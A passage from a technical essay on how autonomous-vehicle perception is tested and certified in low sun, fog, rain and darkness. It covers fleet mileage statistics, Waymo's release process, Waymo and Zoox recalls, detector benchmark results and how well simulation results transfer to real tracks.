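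The time needed to accumulate enough miles depends on the size of the fleet. A contributor to the engineers' discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* calculates that 100 cars would take 400 years to cover 8.8 billion miles, but 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would take 14 years. This is a problem for certification because the cars are already on the road when they accumulate these miles. Ladkin (2025), in the same discussion, points out that aerospace researchers had published the same kind of argument decades earlier.

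Waymo's vehicles have driven 61.5 million miles since 2023, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Even with no deaths, that distance would show only that their fatality rate was below about 4.9 per 100 million miles, which is more than four times the human rate. Injuries are more useful for comparison because Kalra and Paddock's human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles would mean about 47 over the same distance, enough to reveal a large difference. The comparison is rough because the human rate is a national figure that includes rural roads and freeways.

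Waymo says its technology outperforms comparable human benchmarks and greatly reduces crashes that cause injury, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. That may well be true on average even if the technology's safety in low sun remains untested. If low sun accounts for 1 per cent of the 61.5 million miles, human drivers at the average rate would be expected to have about 0.5 injuries in those conditions. Even a fleet several times as dangerous as a human in low sun might have only one or two, which would hardly affect the total.

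Counting encounters gives engineers far more data than counting deaths or injuries, but testing in rare light still requires many encounters. To put an upper limit of 0.1 per cent on the miss rate in low sun, engineers need 3,000 low-sun encounters without a miss. If these make up 1 per cent of all encounters, the fleet needs about 300,000 encounters in total. If the road is wet in a tenth of the low-sun encounters, establishing the same limit for low sun on a wet road requires 3 million.

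These totals assume independent encounters. If the 3,000 come from 100 evenings, with 30 on each and a correlation of 0.1 between results on the same evening, they are equivalent to only about 770 independent encounters, and the limit rises to 0.4 per cent. California's minimum of 50,000 miles is far too short to reach any of these totals. At one pedestrian encounter per mile, it would include about 500 in low sun and perhaps 50 in low sun on a wet road. If the system missed no one in those 50, the upper limit on its miss rate would still be about 6 per cent.

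A fleet of 3,000 cars reaches 300,000 miles when each car has driven 100 miles. For a large operator, driving the distance is therefore easier than showing that there were no misses in the 3,000 low-sun encounters. Showing that requires the audits and comparisons described above.

### How Waymo approves a release

Two papers by Waymo staff describe how the company decides to go ahead without that proof. Webb and colleagues explain that every software upgrade, major hardware change, removal of the operator or significant expansion of the operational design domain (ODD) needs its own readiness decision. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) set out the criteria and the people responsible in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*. Both papers describe the process as Waymo intends it to work.

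Before the evaluation begins, the owner of each test method proposes the performance that the new version should reach. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the proposals, and a Safety Board of executives approves them. Setting the targets first makes it harder to relax a limit once the results are in, as the SMIRK team did with one of its requirements.

Engineers then estimate how the software version would perform without an operator. They run it on recordings of earlier drives, which cover a very large number of miles. They also drive it on public roads with an operator and, after each takeover, simulate what would have happened if the operator had not intervened. Webb and colleagues consider this second method highly credible because the real software controlled the real car for nearly the whole drive.

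The method is weakest for late detections. Suppose the operator brakes for a pedestrian 40 metres away whom the software has not detected. The engineers need to know whether the software would have detected her at 35 metres if the car had kept its speed, but the recording was made while the car was braking. They must generate the missing sensor data or assume an answer. They also have to model how the pedestrian would have reacted, which Webb and colleagues acknowledge adds uncertainty.

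The owners report their results against twelve criteria. One compares the software with a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver in conflicts that other road users cause. Another compares predicted collisions per million miles, at each level of severity, with a human benchmark. Others cover behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, rare situations with a high potential for injury, traffic rules, improper stops, cybersecurity and the handling of known faults. Several assess whether staff have completed a process rather than how well the car drives.

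None of the twelve criteria is a miss rate. The verification criterion can include detection requirements, but under the others a missed pedestrian counts only if it affects how the vehicle drives. A team separate from the people who run the tests writes the safety case, which argues that the criteria are reasonable.

The steering committee drafts a recommendation and the Safety Board decides. No formula combines the results, and no criterion automatically outranks the others, although Favarò and colleagues say that single events have blocked releases. They publish no numerical targets because, they say, industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use. Outsiders can therefore confirm that the process has approval steps, but they cannot tell how strict those steps are.

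### Opening new weather and new cities

When Waymo's Safety Board approves a new version, it also decides where and how much that version may drive. It can leave denser fog out of the operational design domain, release the software to a few cars first, cap the fleet's mileage and divide that mileage among cities. Favarò and colleagues give the example of two cities that have the same permitted range of rainfall but different actual rain. Waymo may allow fewer miles in the city where the weather is less certain.

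A mileage cap limits harm but does not show that the software is safe. If the rate of serious collisions in fog could be as high as one per 100,000 miles, driving 1,000 miles in fog would produce at most 0.01 serious collisions on average. The test would almost certainly end without one, and that result would barely change the estimate of the rate.

In a new city, Waymo's staff first drive the cars manually, then let the software drive with an operator present, and remove the operator after a further readiness decision. Regulators add their own steps. California's motor vehicle department approved a larger driverless area on 21 November 2025. Almost nine months later, the state's utilities commission ruled on Waymo's passenger safety plan for that area and on a new vehicle model, the Ojai (CPUC, 2026). Waymo may also conduct extra internal reviews for a new model or sensor suite, because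 results from the old sensors may not apply.

Operating permissions can also be narrowed. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. Perception had worked, at least in part, but the software did not make the car stop. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from places and times with a high risk of such floods. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists 3,791 affected vehicles.

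Waymo restricted its freeway service twice in 2026 after its cars entered construction zones. In April, six cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and a field safety committee restricted freeway driving until staff had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles, partly because the software sometimes failed to recognise construction zones. It began returning to freeways on 25 June with an update, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

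Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that California banned Waymo from the state's freeways in November after its cars again entered closed construction zones, three of them in Burlingame. Waymo suspended freeway driving across the country and issued another recall. It reported no collisions or injuries and attributed the events to unusual circumstances, so the cause may differ from the one it fixed in June. Still, Waymo's monitoring detected the failures before its readiness reviews predicted them.

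### The Zoox smoke recall

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. Nobody had put out traffic cones yet. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker guided it back out, and nobody was hurt.

Zoox recalled the software on all 105 affected robotaxis because it might not "detect and respond to heavy smoke". Smoke was a foreseeable condition, since ISO 34503 lists it among the attributes of an ODD. But a developer can include smoke in an ODD without testing smoke thick enough to hide a fire crew on a road still open to traffic. The recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), leaves the cause field blank, so it does not show whether the sensors failed to register the smoke or the software registered it but the vehicle kept driving.

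Zoox searched for similar events, found none and updated the whole fleet on 15 July, 25 days after the incident. The Next Web's *Amazon's Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* reports that NHTSA's head had already complained of "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles entering emergency scenes and failing to recognise smoke and flares. Zoox may therefore have found no similar events because its cars seldom meet heavy smoke.

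The notice does not give the number of those encounters. One failure in ten encounters would put the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate at 39 per cent, while one in 1,000 would put it at about 0.5 per cent. Zoox also does not report how the updated software performed in smoke before it went back on the road.

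## How detection changes with light, weather and sensors

Smoke, darkness and glare change a sensor's readings before they reach the network. The early layers of a network that processes camera images respond largely to differences between neighbouring pixels, such as those at the edge of a coat against a road. If a disturbance shrinks those differences or hides them in noise, the network's confidence score can fall below the detection threshold, and the software reports no object.

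### Too little light, or too much

At night, a camera can collect more light by lengthening its exposure, but this blurs anything that moves relative to the camera. Suppose the exposure lasts 30 milliseconds, the car is turning at 20 degrees a second and the camera has 20 pixels per degree. The scene shifts by 12 pixels during the exposure, while a person half a metre wide at 40 metres is about 14 pixels wide. The camera can instead keep the exposure short and amplify the image, but this also amplifies the noise. Lidar and radar send out their own signals, so they work in the dark.

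Low sun causes flare and can saturate pixels. Suppose each pixel holds at most 10,000 electrons. If a sunlit road would produce 30,000 in one pixel and a coat 12,000 in another, both pixels record 10,000, and no later processing can recover the difference. Sunlight also contains the near-infrared light that lidar uses, which makes weak echoes harder to detect, but it does not affect radar.

When a car leaves a tunnel, its camera's exposure is still set for the dark. If the scene outside is 128 times brighter and the camera can halve its exposure once per frame, it needs seven frames to adjust. At ten frames a second, that takes 0.7 seconds, during which a car moving at 50 km/h travels nearly 10 metres. Some cameras combine short and long exposures to reduce this delay.

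Many LED lamps flicker too fast for people to notice, but a camera can record them while they are dark. If a brake light switches on 100 times a second for 2 milliseconds each time, a 1-millisecond exposure falls entirely within the dark interval 70 per cent of the time. If the camera takes exactly ten frames a second, every frame captures the same point in the cycle, so the light could look dark for the whole approach.

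### Water, dirt and changed hardware

Fog droplets are hundredths of a millimetre across. They are large enough to scatter light but much smaller than the 4-millimetre wavelength of a typical car radar, so radar loses little signal in fog. Raindrops can be as wide as the radar's wavelength, so heavy rain weakens its signal and adds echoes. At night, a wet road reflects headlights and lamps into the camera.

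Dirt on a lens hides or blurs the same part of every frame. This is especially dangerous because a person on a collision course with a steadily moving car stays in almost the same direction from the camera, so a patch of dirt could hide her until her image grew larger than the patch. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) provides some indirect evidence of the effect of dirt. Simulated obstruction of the glass caused the largest loss of accuracy in all 23 video models tested. But these models answer questions about videos instead of locating objects, and the researchers applied each disturbance to different videos.

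Vibration or a knock can turn a sensor slightly, so that its calibration no longer matches its orientation. Suppose a camera 1.5 metres above the road estimates a person's distance from where their feet meet the ground. If the camera tilts by half a degree, it could place someone 30 metres away at 36 metres. A sideways turn of the same size would shift the person's estimated position by 26 centimetres, enough for lidar points from their body to fall on the background in the camera image.

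A replacement camera may remove noise, sharpen edges or compress images differently from the original. People may not notice the difference, but it changes the pixel values the network receives. Image compression alone can have a large effect. *GIFT* reports that on Cityscapes-C, a set of street images with 15 artificial disturbances, strong and weak JPEG compression together cut an older detector's average score from 42.2 to 15.1.

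| Cause | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | noise or motion blur | little effect | none |
| Low sun | saturation and flare | shorter range | none |
| Tunnel exit | overexposed frames | more background light | little effect |
| LED flicker | lamps look dark | none | none |
| Fog | low contrast | weak returns, false echoes | little effect |
| Heavy rain | streaks, reflections, drops on lens | lost and false returns | weaker signal, extra echoes |
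| Dirt | hidden or blurred patch | blocked pulses | weaker signal if thick or wet |
| Calibration drift | wrong position | wrong position | wrong position |
| Replacement sensor | different colours, noise and sharpness | different point pattern or threshold | different resolution or filtering |

### Scores by condition

Benchmarks usually measure detection by mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100. For each class, testers gradually lower the detector's confidence threshold to find more of the real objects, calculate the share of its boxes that are correct along the way, then average the results. A box typically counts as correct if it has the right class and its overlap with the labelled box is at least half the total area the two cover. The score combines misses with false detections and treats images separately, so it is not a miss rate per encounter.

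*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images and tested them on real images of fog, rain, snow and night. The average score across people, cars, buses and trucks fell by 50 to 63 per cent at night. The night set contained 829 people but only 57 buses and 22 trucks, so the results for people are more reliable. The table shows how much the score for people fell.

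| Detector | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 13% | 27% | 9% | 42% |
| YOLOv8m | 10% | 24% | 11% | 35% |
| YOLO11m | 10% | 24% | 10% | 35% |
| Faster R-CNN | 9% | 21% | 4% | 37% |
| DETR | 11% | 27% | 1% | 49% |

YOLO11m, the best of the five networks in clear weather, missed 45 per cent of labelled people on clear days and 64 per cent at night. Many of those it missed may have been too far away to matter yet. Its confidence scores were still accurate at night, differing from the share of boxes that were correct by an average of under 2 percentage points. That measure covers only the boxes the network produces, so a network can have accurate confidence scores and still miss a very large share of people.

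Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses solely to the change in conditions, but their clear and adverse images came from different datasets, so some of the loss could come from different cameras or streets. This may also explain why fog appeared almost harmless, with average losses of 0 to 3 per cent. The detectors scored worse on people in fog, but better scores on only 23 buses offset this in the average.

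A second study, *RT-SDGOD* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), found the highest miss rate in fog. It compared nine real-time detectors, again trained only on clear daytime images. The best, RF-DETR-L, missed 8.6 per cent of objects on clear days, 11.9 per cent on clear nights and 28.6 per cent in daytime fog. The two studies used different images, so "fog" is too vague a condition class unless testers also record visibility.

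Networks that analyse farm images are similarly sensitive to light. *AgroVisNet* (2026) tested a network that identifies crop diseases from photographs. Its accuracy fell from 99.6 per cent on the original images to 24 per cent after the strongest artificial brightening and 23 per cent after the strongest darkening. Blur had little effect except at the most extreme setting. In outdoor tests of apple detection, *Sensing-based Robustness Challenges in Agricultural Robotic Harvesting* (2025) found a lower detection rate in direct sun than in shade. A farm robot's obstacle detector would face the same changes in light, although neither of these networks was used to detect people.

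Older benchmark results no longer describe the best detectors. *GIFT* (2026) compares a new detector with Faster R-CNN, long a standard baseline, on Cityscapes-C. Under simulated photon noise, Faster R-CNN's score fell from 42.2 to 1.1. The new detector did much better, but its score still fell by more than half, from 62.7 to 25.1.

### When night and rain coincide

Zhang and colleagues also tested the detectors in darkness and rain together. *Prototype-Anchored Generalized Manifold Regression for Unknown-Domain Object Detection* (2026) explains that this combination is difficult because low light reduces visibility across the whole image, while rain streaks corrupt parts of it. A streak may therefore hide an edge that is still visible in the dark.

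RF-DETR-L missed 11.9 per cent of objects on clear nights, 16.9 per cent in rain at dusk and 26.7 per cent in rain at night. If a gate allowed a per-frame miss rate of up to 20 per cent in each condition, the detector would pass the first two and fail the third.

The miss rate for the combination can be written as:

m(night, rain) = m₀ + Δ_night + Δ_rain + I

Here m₀ is the miss rate on a clear day, each Δ is the increase that one condition causes alone, and I is any further change when the conditions occur together. For RF-DETR-L, the first three terms add up to 8.6 + 3.3 + 8.3 = 20.2 per cent. The measured rate was 26.7 per cent, so I is 6.5 percentage points. This is only an estimate, because the images show different scenes and the benchmark has no daytime rain. Dusk already includes some of the effect of darkness, so the true interaction may be larger.

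The average precision scores reported by Zhang and colleagues and by *GIFT* follow the same pattern. The last column shows the score expected if night and rain each reduced performance by the same proportion when combined as they did alone.

| Detector | Clear day | Clear night | Rain at dusk | Rain at night | Expected in rain at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 56.2 | 35.8 | 28.0 | 14.2 | 17.8 |
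| RF-DETR-L | 68.6 | 56.4 | 52.6 | 33.5 | 43.2 |
| RF-DETR-L, improved training | 68.9 | 58.0 | 56.2 | 39.0 | 47.3 |
| GIFT | 76.0 | 63.3 | 65.9 | 49.9 | 54.9 |

All four detectors scored lower than expected, but for Faster R-CNN this depends on how the expected score is calculated. Adding its two losses predicts a score of 7.6, which is below the measured 14.2. The three newer detectors scored lower than expected by either method.

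A test that varies one factor at a time cannot measure I. With five factors at three levels each, such a test covers 11 settings, one baseline and two changes to each factor. The other 232 of the 243 possible settings change at least two factors at once. Public test data often has the same limitation. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a set of artificially degraded driving videos, applies only one disturbance to each clip. Researchers can use its software to apply several disturbances to the same clip, but adding rain to a dark image would not necessarily make the road reflect headlights.

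### Glare and fog in the CARLA simulator

Simulation makes it practical to test all 243 combinations of cloud, rain, fog, and the sun's height and direction. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) did so in the CARLA simulator at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. They tested each combination at four levels of obstruction, for a total of 972 scenarios, and added 1,056 more with harsher weather and more kinds of obstruction.

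In each scenario, a car approached a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h). Five detectors trained on everyday photographs processed the camera images, and the researchers averaged their confidence that a stop sign was present. To pass, the average had to reach 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres of the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road, and then stay above 0.75.

Fog density and the sun's height affected detection more than the other weather settings. In one fog case, the sun was 10 degrees above the horizon and the researchers had altered the sign's colour, contrast and texture. The average confidence at the stopping distance was 0.02, and it did not reach 0.75 until the car was 11 or 12 metres from the sign.

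The glare case is less convincing. The researchers used the same kind of altered sign and placed the sun directly ahead. Confidence was about 0.40 at the stopping distance, rose to 0.82 at 19.55 metres and fell back to 0.40 three metres later. But the altered sign also scored about 0.40 at the stopping distance in clear weather with a high sun, so glare had no visible effect at the distance that decided the test. The researchers also set the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, which they treat as night elsewhere in the study.

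The pass criterion was too lenient in rain because the researchers used the dry stopping distance throughout. Their formula gives a stopping distance of about 51 metres on wet asphalt for a driver with a one-second reaction time. A car that recognised the sign at 26 metres could therefore pass the test but fail to stop before the sign.

These results are simulated, and Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that CARLA simplifies weather and leaves out the motion blur of real cameras. They also drove a real car towards a stop sign partly hidden by a person. At 25 mph, the stopping distance was 19 metres, but average confidence was near zero at that distance and reached 0.75 only at about 13 metres. The real drives support the finding that obstruction delays detection, but they did not include fog or glare. The study therefore supports testing combinations of conditions more strongly than it supports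 any particular limit on fog or sun angle.

### Proofs between test points

Testing all combinations still leaves gaps between the chosen levels, which Ghalan and colleagues covered for their steering networks with bound propagation. A small example shows how it works. Let s be the strength of a disturbance, from 0 to 1, and suppose a network adds the outputs of two units:

max(0, 2s − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2s)

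The first unit's output never exceeds s and the second's never exceeds 1 − s, so their sum never exceeds 1. Bounding each unit separately would give a limit of 2, because each can output at most 1. The method therefore draws straight lines above and below each unit's output as s varies, and carries these lines through the layers. Ghalan and colleagues also divided the range of s into 16 parts, because the limits are tighter over short ranges.

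They then had to decide how large a steering error was acceptable. The simulated car had 0.668 metres of room on each side of its lane. If a steering error Δδ lasts for T seconds, the car drifts sideways by approximately:

y = v²T²Δδ / (2L)

Here v is the speed and L is the distance between the axles. At 20 mph and T = 1.85 seconds, a constant error of about 0.84 degrees would use up all the room. The proof limits the average steering change along the route because brief errors in opposite directions cancel out.

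On one road, the network trained only on clear images passed the test at full strength, with an average steering change of 0.69 times the limit in fog and 0.37 times in low sun. The change was largest at intermediate strengths, where it exceeded the limit, reaching 1.01 times at 41 per cent fog and 1.87 times at 60 per cent low sun. When driven, the network left its lane on every lap in fog and every lap in low sun.

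The method also rejected a network that drove successfully in fog and at night. The method allowed the disturbance to change strength at each of 133 positions, and some patterns pushed the average just beyond the limit. Real fog comes in patches, but the patches would have to be arranged so that their steering effects added up. The researchers did not run the car with those patterns to see whether it would leave its lane.

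A network can pass the proof and still leave the car no room to spare. One network passed the proof for low sun but used all 0.668 metres of available room on a driven lap. The proof covers only the change that low sun causes, and this network was already drifting in clear conditions.

The proof applies to a real camera only if the blended images resemble what that camera would record. Ghalan and colleagues took both images in each pair from exactly the same simulated position, which is difficult to do on a real road. Blending also fails to reproduce some physical changes. An equal blend of images with the sun at 10 and 50 degrees contains two faint suns instead of one at 30 degrees. If dense fog lets through 5 per cent of the light from a person, fog half as dense lets through about 22 per cent, but an equal blend of the clear and foggy images keeps 52 per cent.

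The proof also covers one speed and leaves out rain, lens dirt and a camera's random noise. Allowing any small change to any pixel would not solve this, because a range wide enough to include night would also include images that no camera could produce. A proof for pedestrian detection would need to show that the confidence score stays high enough for long enough to trigger braking. That would be harder because bound propagation takes more computation as networks grow, and object detectors are usually much larger than these steering networks.

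### More varied training

Steering networks trained on clear, fog, night and low-sun images stayed in their lane in all four conditions on both roads. Networks trained only on clear images left their lane at night and in low sun.

Detectors can also benefit from broad training before they learn to recognise road users. In *GIFT*, Faster R-CNN averaged 27.9 across night, fog and the two rain conditions. A detector built on DINOv2, a network already trained on a large image collection, averaged 54.1 with DINOv2 unchanged, and the paper's new method raised this to 59.4. Most of the improvement therefore came from switching to the DINOv2 detector, which also differed from Faster R-CNN in other ways. *CD-FKD* (2026) used another training method and averaged 38.3 on the same four conditions.

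The most accurate detector may be too slow for a car. GIFT processed 5.2 images a second on the study's graphics card, and a car at 50 km/h would travel 2.7 metres between images. A faster computer or a smaller network could reduce this delay, but GIFT's score is not evidence of how well a smaller network would perform.

Zhang and colleagues improved RF-DETR-L without slowing it down. They had found that such detectors often rely on a few small parts of an object, and that their confidence falls sharply when those parts are blurred. They therefore trained the network to use several parts of each object and to respond consistently to altered images. The miss rate fell from 26.7 to 21.6 per cent in rain at night and from 28.6 to 24.5 per cent in fog.

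Training that improves detection in one condition can worsen it in another. Zhang and colleagues also tried randomly shifting the internal feature values of a different detector, DEIMv2-L, during training. Its score rose from 51.0 to 54.5 in rain at dusk but fell from 43.4 to 42.3 in fog.

### Adding other sensors

A car can combine camera, lidar and radar data, a method called sensor fusion. If the software reports an object whenever either of two sensors detects one, it misses only the objects that both miss. Let their miss rates be m₁ and m₂, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The combined miss rate is:

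m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

Suppose a camera misses 27 per cent of objects in rain at night and a lidar misses 10 per cent. If their misses are independent, the combination misses 2.7 per cent. With a correlation of 0.3, it misses 6.7 per cent.

Accepting a detection from either sensor also adds false alarms, such as the lidar's fog echoes on the Osnabrück test stand. Developers can require both sensors to agree, but the software then misses anything that either sensor misses. A network that combines the raw data can learn when to rely on each sensor if its training includes the conditions in which they fail.

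Tests of fusion need to reproduce those failures in both sensors at once. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) uses a benchmark that adds artificial rain, fog and strong sunlight to camera and lidar data. The benchmark is useful for comparing methods, but to support a safety case, its developers would also need to show that the artificial weather affects the two sensors together as real weather does. The paper also describes recordings from real fog with visibility of 20 to 100 metres, which could help check the artificial fog.

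Thermal cameras detect the heat people give off, so they need no street lighting and are much less vulnerable to headlight glare. But they depend on a temperature difference between a person and the background. A coat with a surface temperature of 25 °C stands out against a road at 10 °C but may almost disappear against one at 25 °C. Rain can cool the coat, and dense fog weakens the signal. Ordinary glass blocks the wavelengths that most thermal cameras use, so the camera usually has to sit outside the windscreen, where it can get dirty.

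Radar would complement a camera well in fog and darkness. A thermal camera would be more useful at night than on a warm evening when the road is as warm as a person. Mud thrown up by a lorry could cover several sensors at once. To justify relying on an extra sensor, developers need to count, for each class of conditions, how often it detects people the first sensor missed.

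## Whether results carry over from one stage to the next

Once testers count misses separately for each condition class, they can write down what staged testing assumes. The overall miss rate at a site is:

R = Σ p(c)·r(c)

Here c is a condition class, p(c) is the share of encounters that fall in it, and r(c) is the miss rate within it. Simulation and track tests can estimate r(c) but not p(c), because the tester decides how many encounters to run in each class, such as low sun. Only operation shows how often low sun occurs, and it may also produce conditions that nobody listed.

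A developer who moves to the next stage based on earlier results assumes that r(c) will stay about the same, that p(c) fits the new site, and that the list of classes is nearly complete. In the example below, one rare class accounts for most of the total.

| Condition class | Share of encounters | True miss rate | Contribution to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Lit night | 9% | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
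| Low sun | 1% | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| All | 100% | | 0.00068 |

Low sun accounts for 1 per cent of the encounters and almost three quarters of the misses. If a simulator that leaves out lens flare gives a low-sun miss rate of 0.005, the estimate of R is 0.00023, about a third of its true value, even though the simulator is exactly right for the other 99 per cent of encounters.

If the developer moves the same software to a city where 3 per cent of encounters are in low sun and 88 per cent are in ordinary daylight, the true R is about 0.0017, two and a half times the rate at the old site. A developer who relied on both the simulator and the old site's frequencies would expect 0.00023 and get more than seven times as many misses as expected.

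### The GoMentum pedestrian tests

The most direct way to test whether r(c) carries over is to run the same cases in two stages and compare the verdicts. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with a full-size car at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. The car ran Apollo, an open-source driving system whose neural networks detected obstacles from lidar data. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian who was crossing the road hesitated and then walked on.

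The researchers built a digital copy of the site and varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they paused. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. About 2 per cent of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The researchers then chose seven cases and repeated them on the track with a dummy.

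| Verdict in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Fremont and colleagues report that 62.5 per cent of the runs from unsafe simulated cases were unsafe on the track, and 93.3 per cent of the runs from safe ones were safe. Both rates come from very few runs. One of the 15 runs from safe cases was unsafe, so the true share of unsafe runs could be as high as 28 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. For the five clearly safe runs alone, the limit is 45 per cent. Even these limits are optimistic, because the 15 runs repeated only five cases.

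The safety margin in simulation poorly predicted the margin on the track. In the case that was safe in simulation but went wrong on the track, the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, further than in one of the clearly safe cases, but the real car came within 1.94 metres. In five track runs of another case, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Some of this variation arose because someone had to start the pedestrian dummy by hand when a timer ran out. But when the researchers fed timings recorded on the track into the simulator, the simulated car's path still differed from the real one. They concluded that the simulator was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

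In the only collision, the software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second, and the car crept forward into it. Fremont and colleagues attribute four of the other five unsafe runs to bad planning and one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path. The simulator had also marked the collision case as unsafe, but they diagnosed only the track runs, so it is unclear whether the simulated car missed the pedestrian too. If it failed because of bad planning, engineers who relied on the simulation would have fixed the planner but not the detector.

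The study provides one failure relevant to learned perception, in one manoeuvre, and did not vary light or weather. The sample is small partly because the tests took so much labour. Eight people spent half a day setting up the scene and another half-day completing about 25 runs.

### The 1:16-scale car

A small car makes many more comparisons practical. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, used a one-sixteenth-scale electric car with a top speed of 5 km/h, on an 11-metre track and in a simulated copy of it. Three neural network designs steered the car from camera images. As the car drove, software altered the images by adding noise, blur or artificial weather, changing the brightness, or reducing the image quality, each at five strengths. The car drove one lap in simulation and one on the real track for each of the 285 combinations of network, alteration and strength.

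The car completed 88 laps without leaving the road in simulation and 79 in reality. These totals look reassuring, but the published results look less so when added up by type of alteration.

| Image alteration | Laps in each setting | Passed in simulation | Passed on the real track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Weather | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness, contrast, saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
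| Reduced image quality | 45 | 30 | 35 |

The simulator greatly underestimated failures from changes in light and somewhat overestimated those from weather, so the errors partly cancelled in the total. Individual pass-or-fail results changed even more often. In one analysis by Stocco and colleagues, 25 of 86 combinations that had passed in simulation (29 per cent) failed on the real track.

Adding a fixed pattern designed to mislead the network reversed the direction of the error again, so that simulation underestimated success. Four of 36 laps succeeded in simulation, compared with 14 in reality.

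Stocco and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of real tests. They randomly switched off parts of each network many times, measured how much its steering varied, and selected for real testing only the simulated passes with above-median variation. This cut the real tests from 86 to 42 and still found 21 of the 25 failures. They report the loss as 5 per cent, or four missed failures out of all 86 combinations. For a gate, the more relevant rate is 9 per cent, or four failures among the 44 tests that engineers would have skipped. In all four, the car left the track and could not get back.

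The 29 per cent comes from tests with a small car and is not an estimate for full-size cars. The small car had no pedestrians to detect, and its fog was a digital effect added to the camera image. The researchers also trained separate networks for the two settings, one on simulated images and one on real ones, so some of the disagreement may come from training rather than the simulator. In certification, the same network should pass through both stages. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that tests on a scaled car don't by themselves show that results transfer to a full-size one, and only one of the 235 studies they mapped set out to examine whether such a car is a valid substitute.

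Tests of full-size cars published in 2026 don't fill this gap. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source driving system Autoware in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. It collided in 79 per cent of tests in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk and in none of those at a crosswalk. On the real track, a Tesla passed two kinds of test and a Lincoln ran Autoware in a few more. The researchers intended these runs to show that the method was feasible. The Tesla's passes aren't evidence about the simulated results, which came from different software. The study also covered only daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather.

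### A better measure than agreement

When most tests are easy, agreement rates can make a simulator seem more reliable than it is. *SimFusion* (2026) compared a fast, simple simulator with a slower, more detailed one. Their pass-or-fail results matched in 78.5 per cent of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3 per cent for another. But most of the matches were passes, and both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7 per cent of scenarios. These figures imply that when at least one simulator reported a failure, both did so no more than about 7 per cent of the time.

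To set a gate between two stages, testers need to know how often a pass in the earlier stage becomes a failure in the later one. *SimVerity* (2026), which is not specific to vehicles, proposes this rate as a standard measure of whether a simulator's pass/fail results can be trusted. The rate was one in 15 for the GoMentum simulator and 25 in 86 for the small-car simulator.

### Reweighting by operating frequency

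Testers deliberately include a much higher proportion of difficult encounters than a car meets in ordinary service, which distorts the average result. Reweighting corrects this by weighting each result by p/q, where p is the share of its condition class in operation and q is that class's share in the tests.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 tests are in low sun, and the software misses the pedestrian in 25 of those and in none of the others. The raw miss rate is 2.5 per cent. If low sun makes up 1 per cent of real encounters, each low-sun result has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The 25 misses then count as half a miss, so the weighted miss rate is 0.5/1,000 = 0.0005, or 0.05 per cent, which is the contribution of low sun in the opening example.

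Liu and colleagues used a more detailed version called importance sampling. They made simulated drivers perform dangerous manoeuvres much more often than real ones do, then gave each resulting crash correspondingly less weight when calculating the crash rate. They estimated about three crashes per 1,000 miles for Autoware, roughly 1,000 times the human rate, without having to simulate hundreds of millions of miles of ordinary driving. They had first checked the traffic model against Michigan crash data from 2016 to 2021 and found 2.93 simulated crashes per million miles of human driving, compared with 3.00 real ones. This check supports the accuracy of the simulated traffic, but not of the simulated light or sensors.

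Reweighting assumes that r(c) is correct and that p(c) is known. Estimating p(c) is difficult because it is a share of encounters rather than of hours. Weather records show how long the sun was low, but if children walk to school at that time, low sun accounts for a larger share of encounters with pedestrians than of the day. Reweighting also cannot account for a condition that never appeared in the tests, however common it turns out to be.

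### The cell method and its two robots

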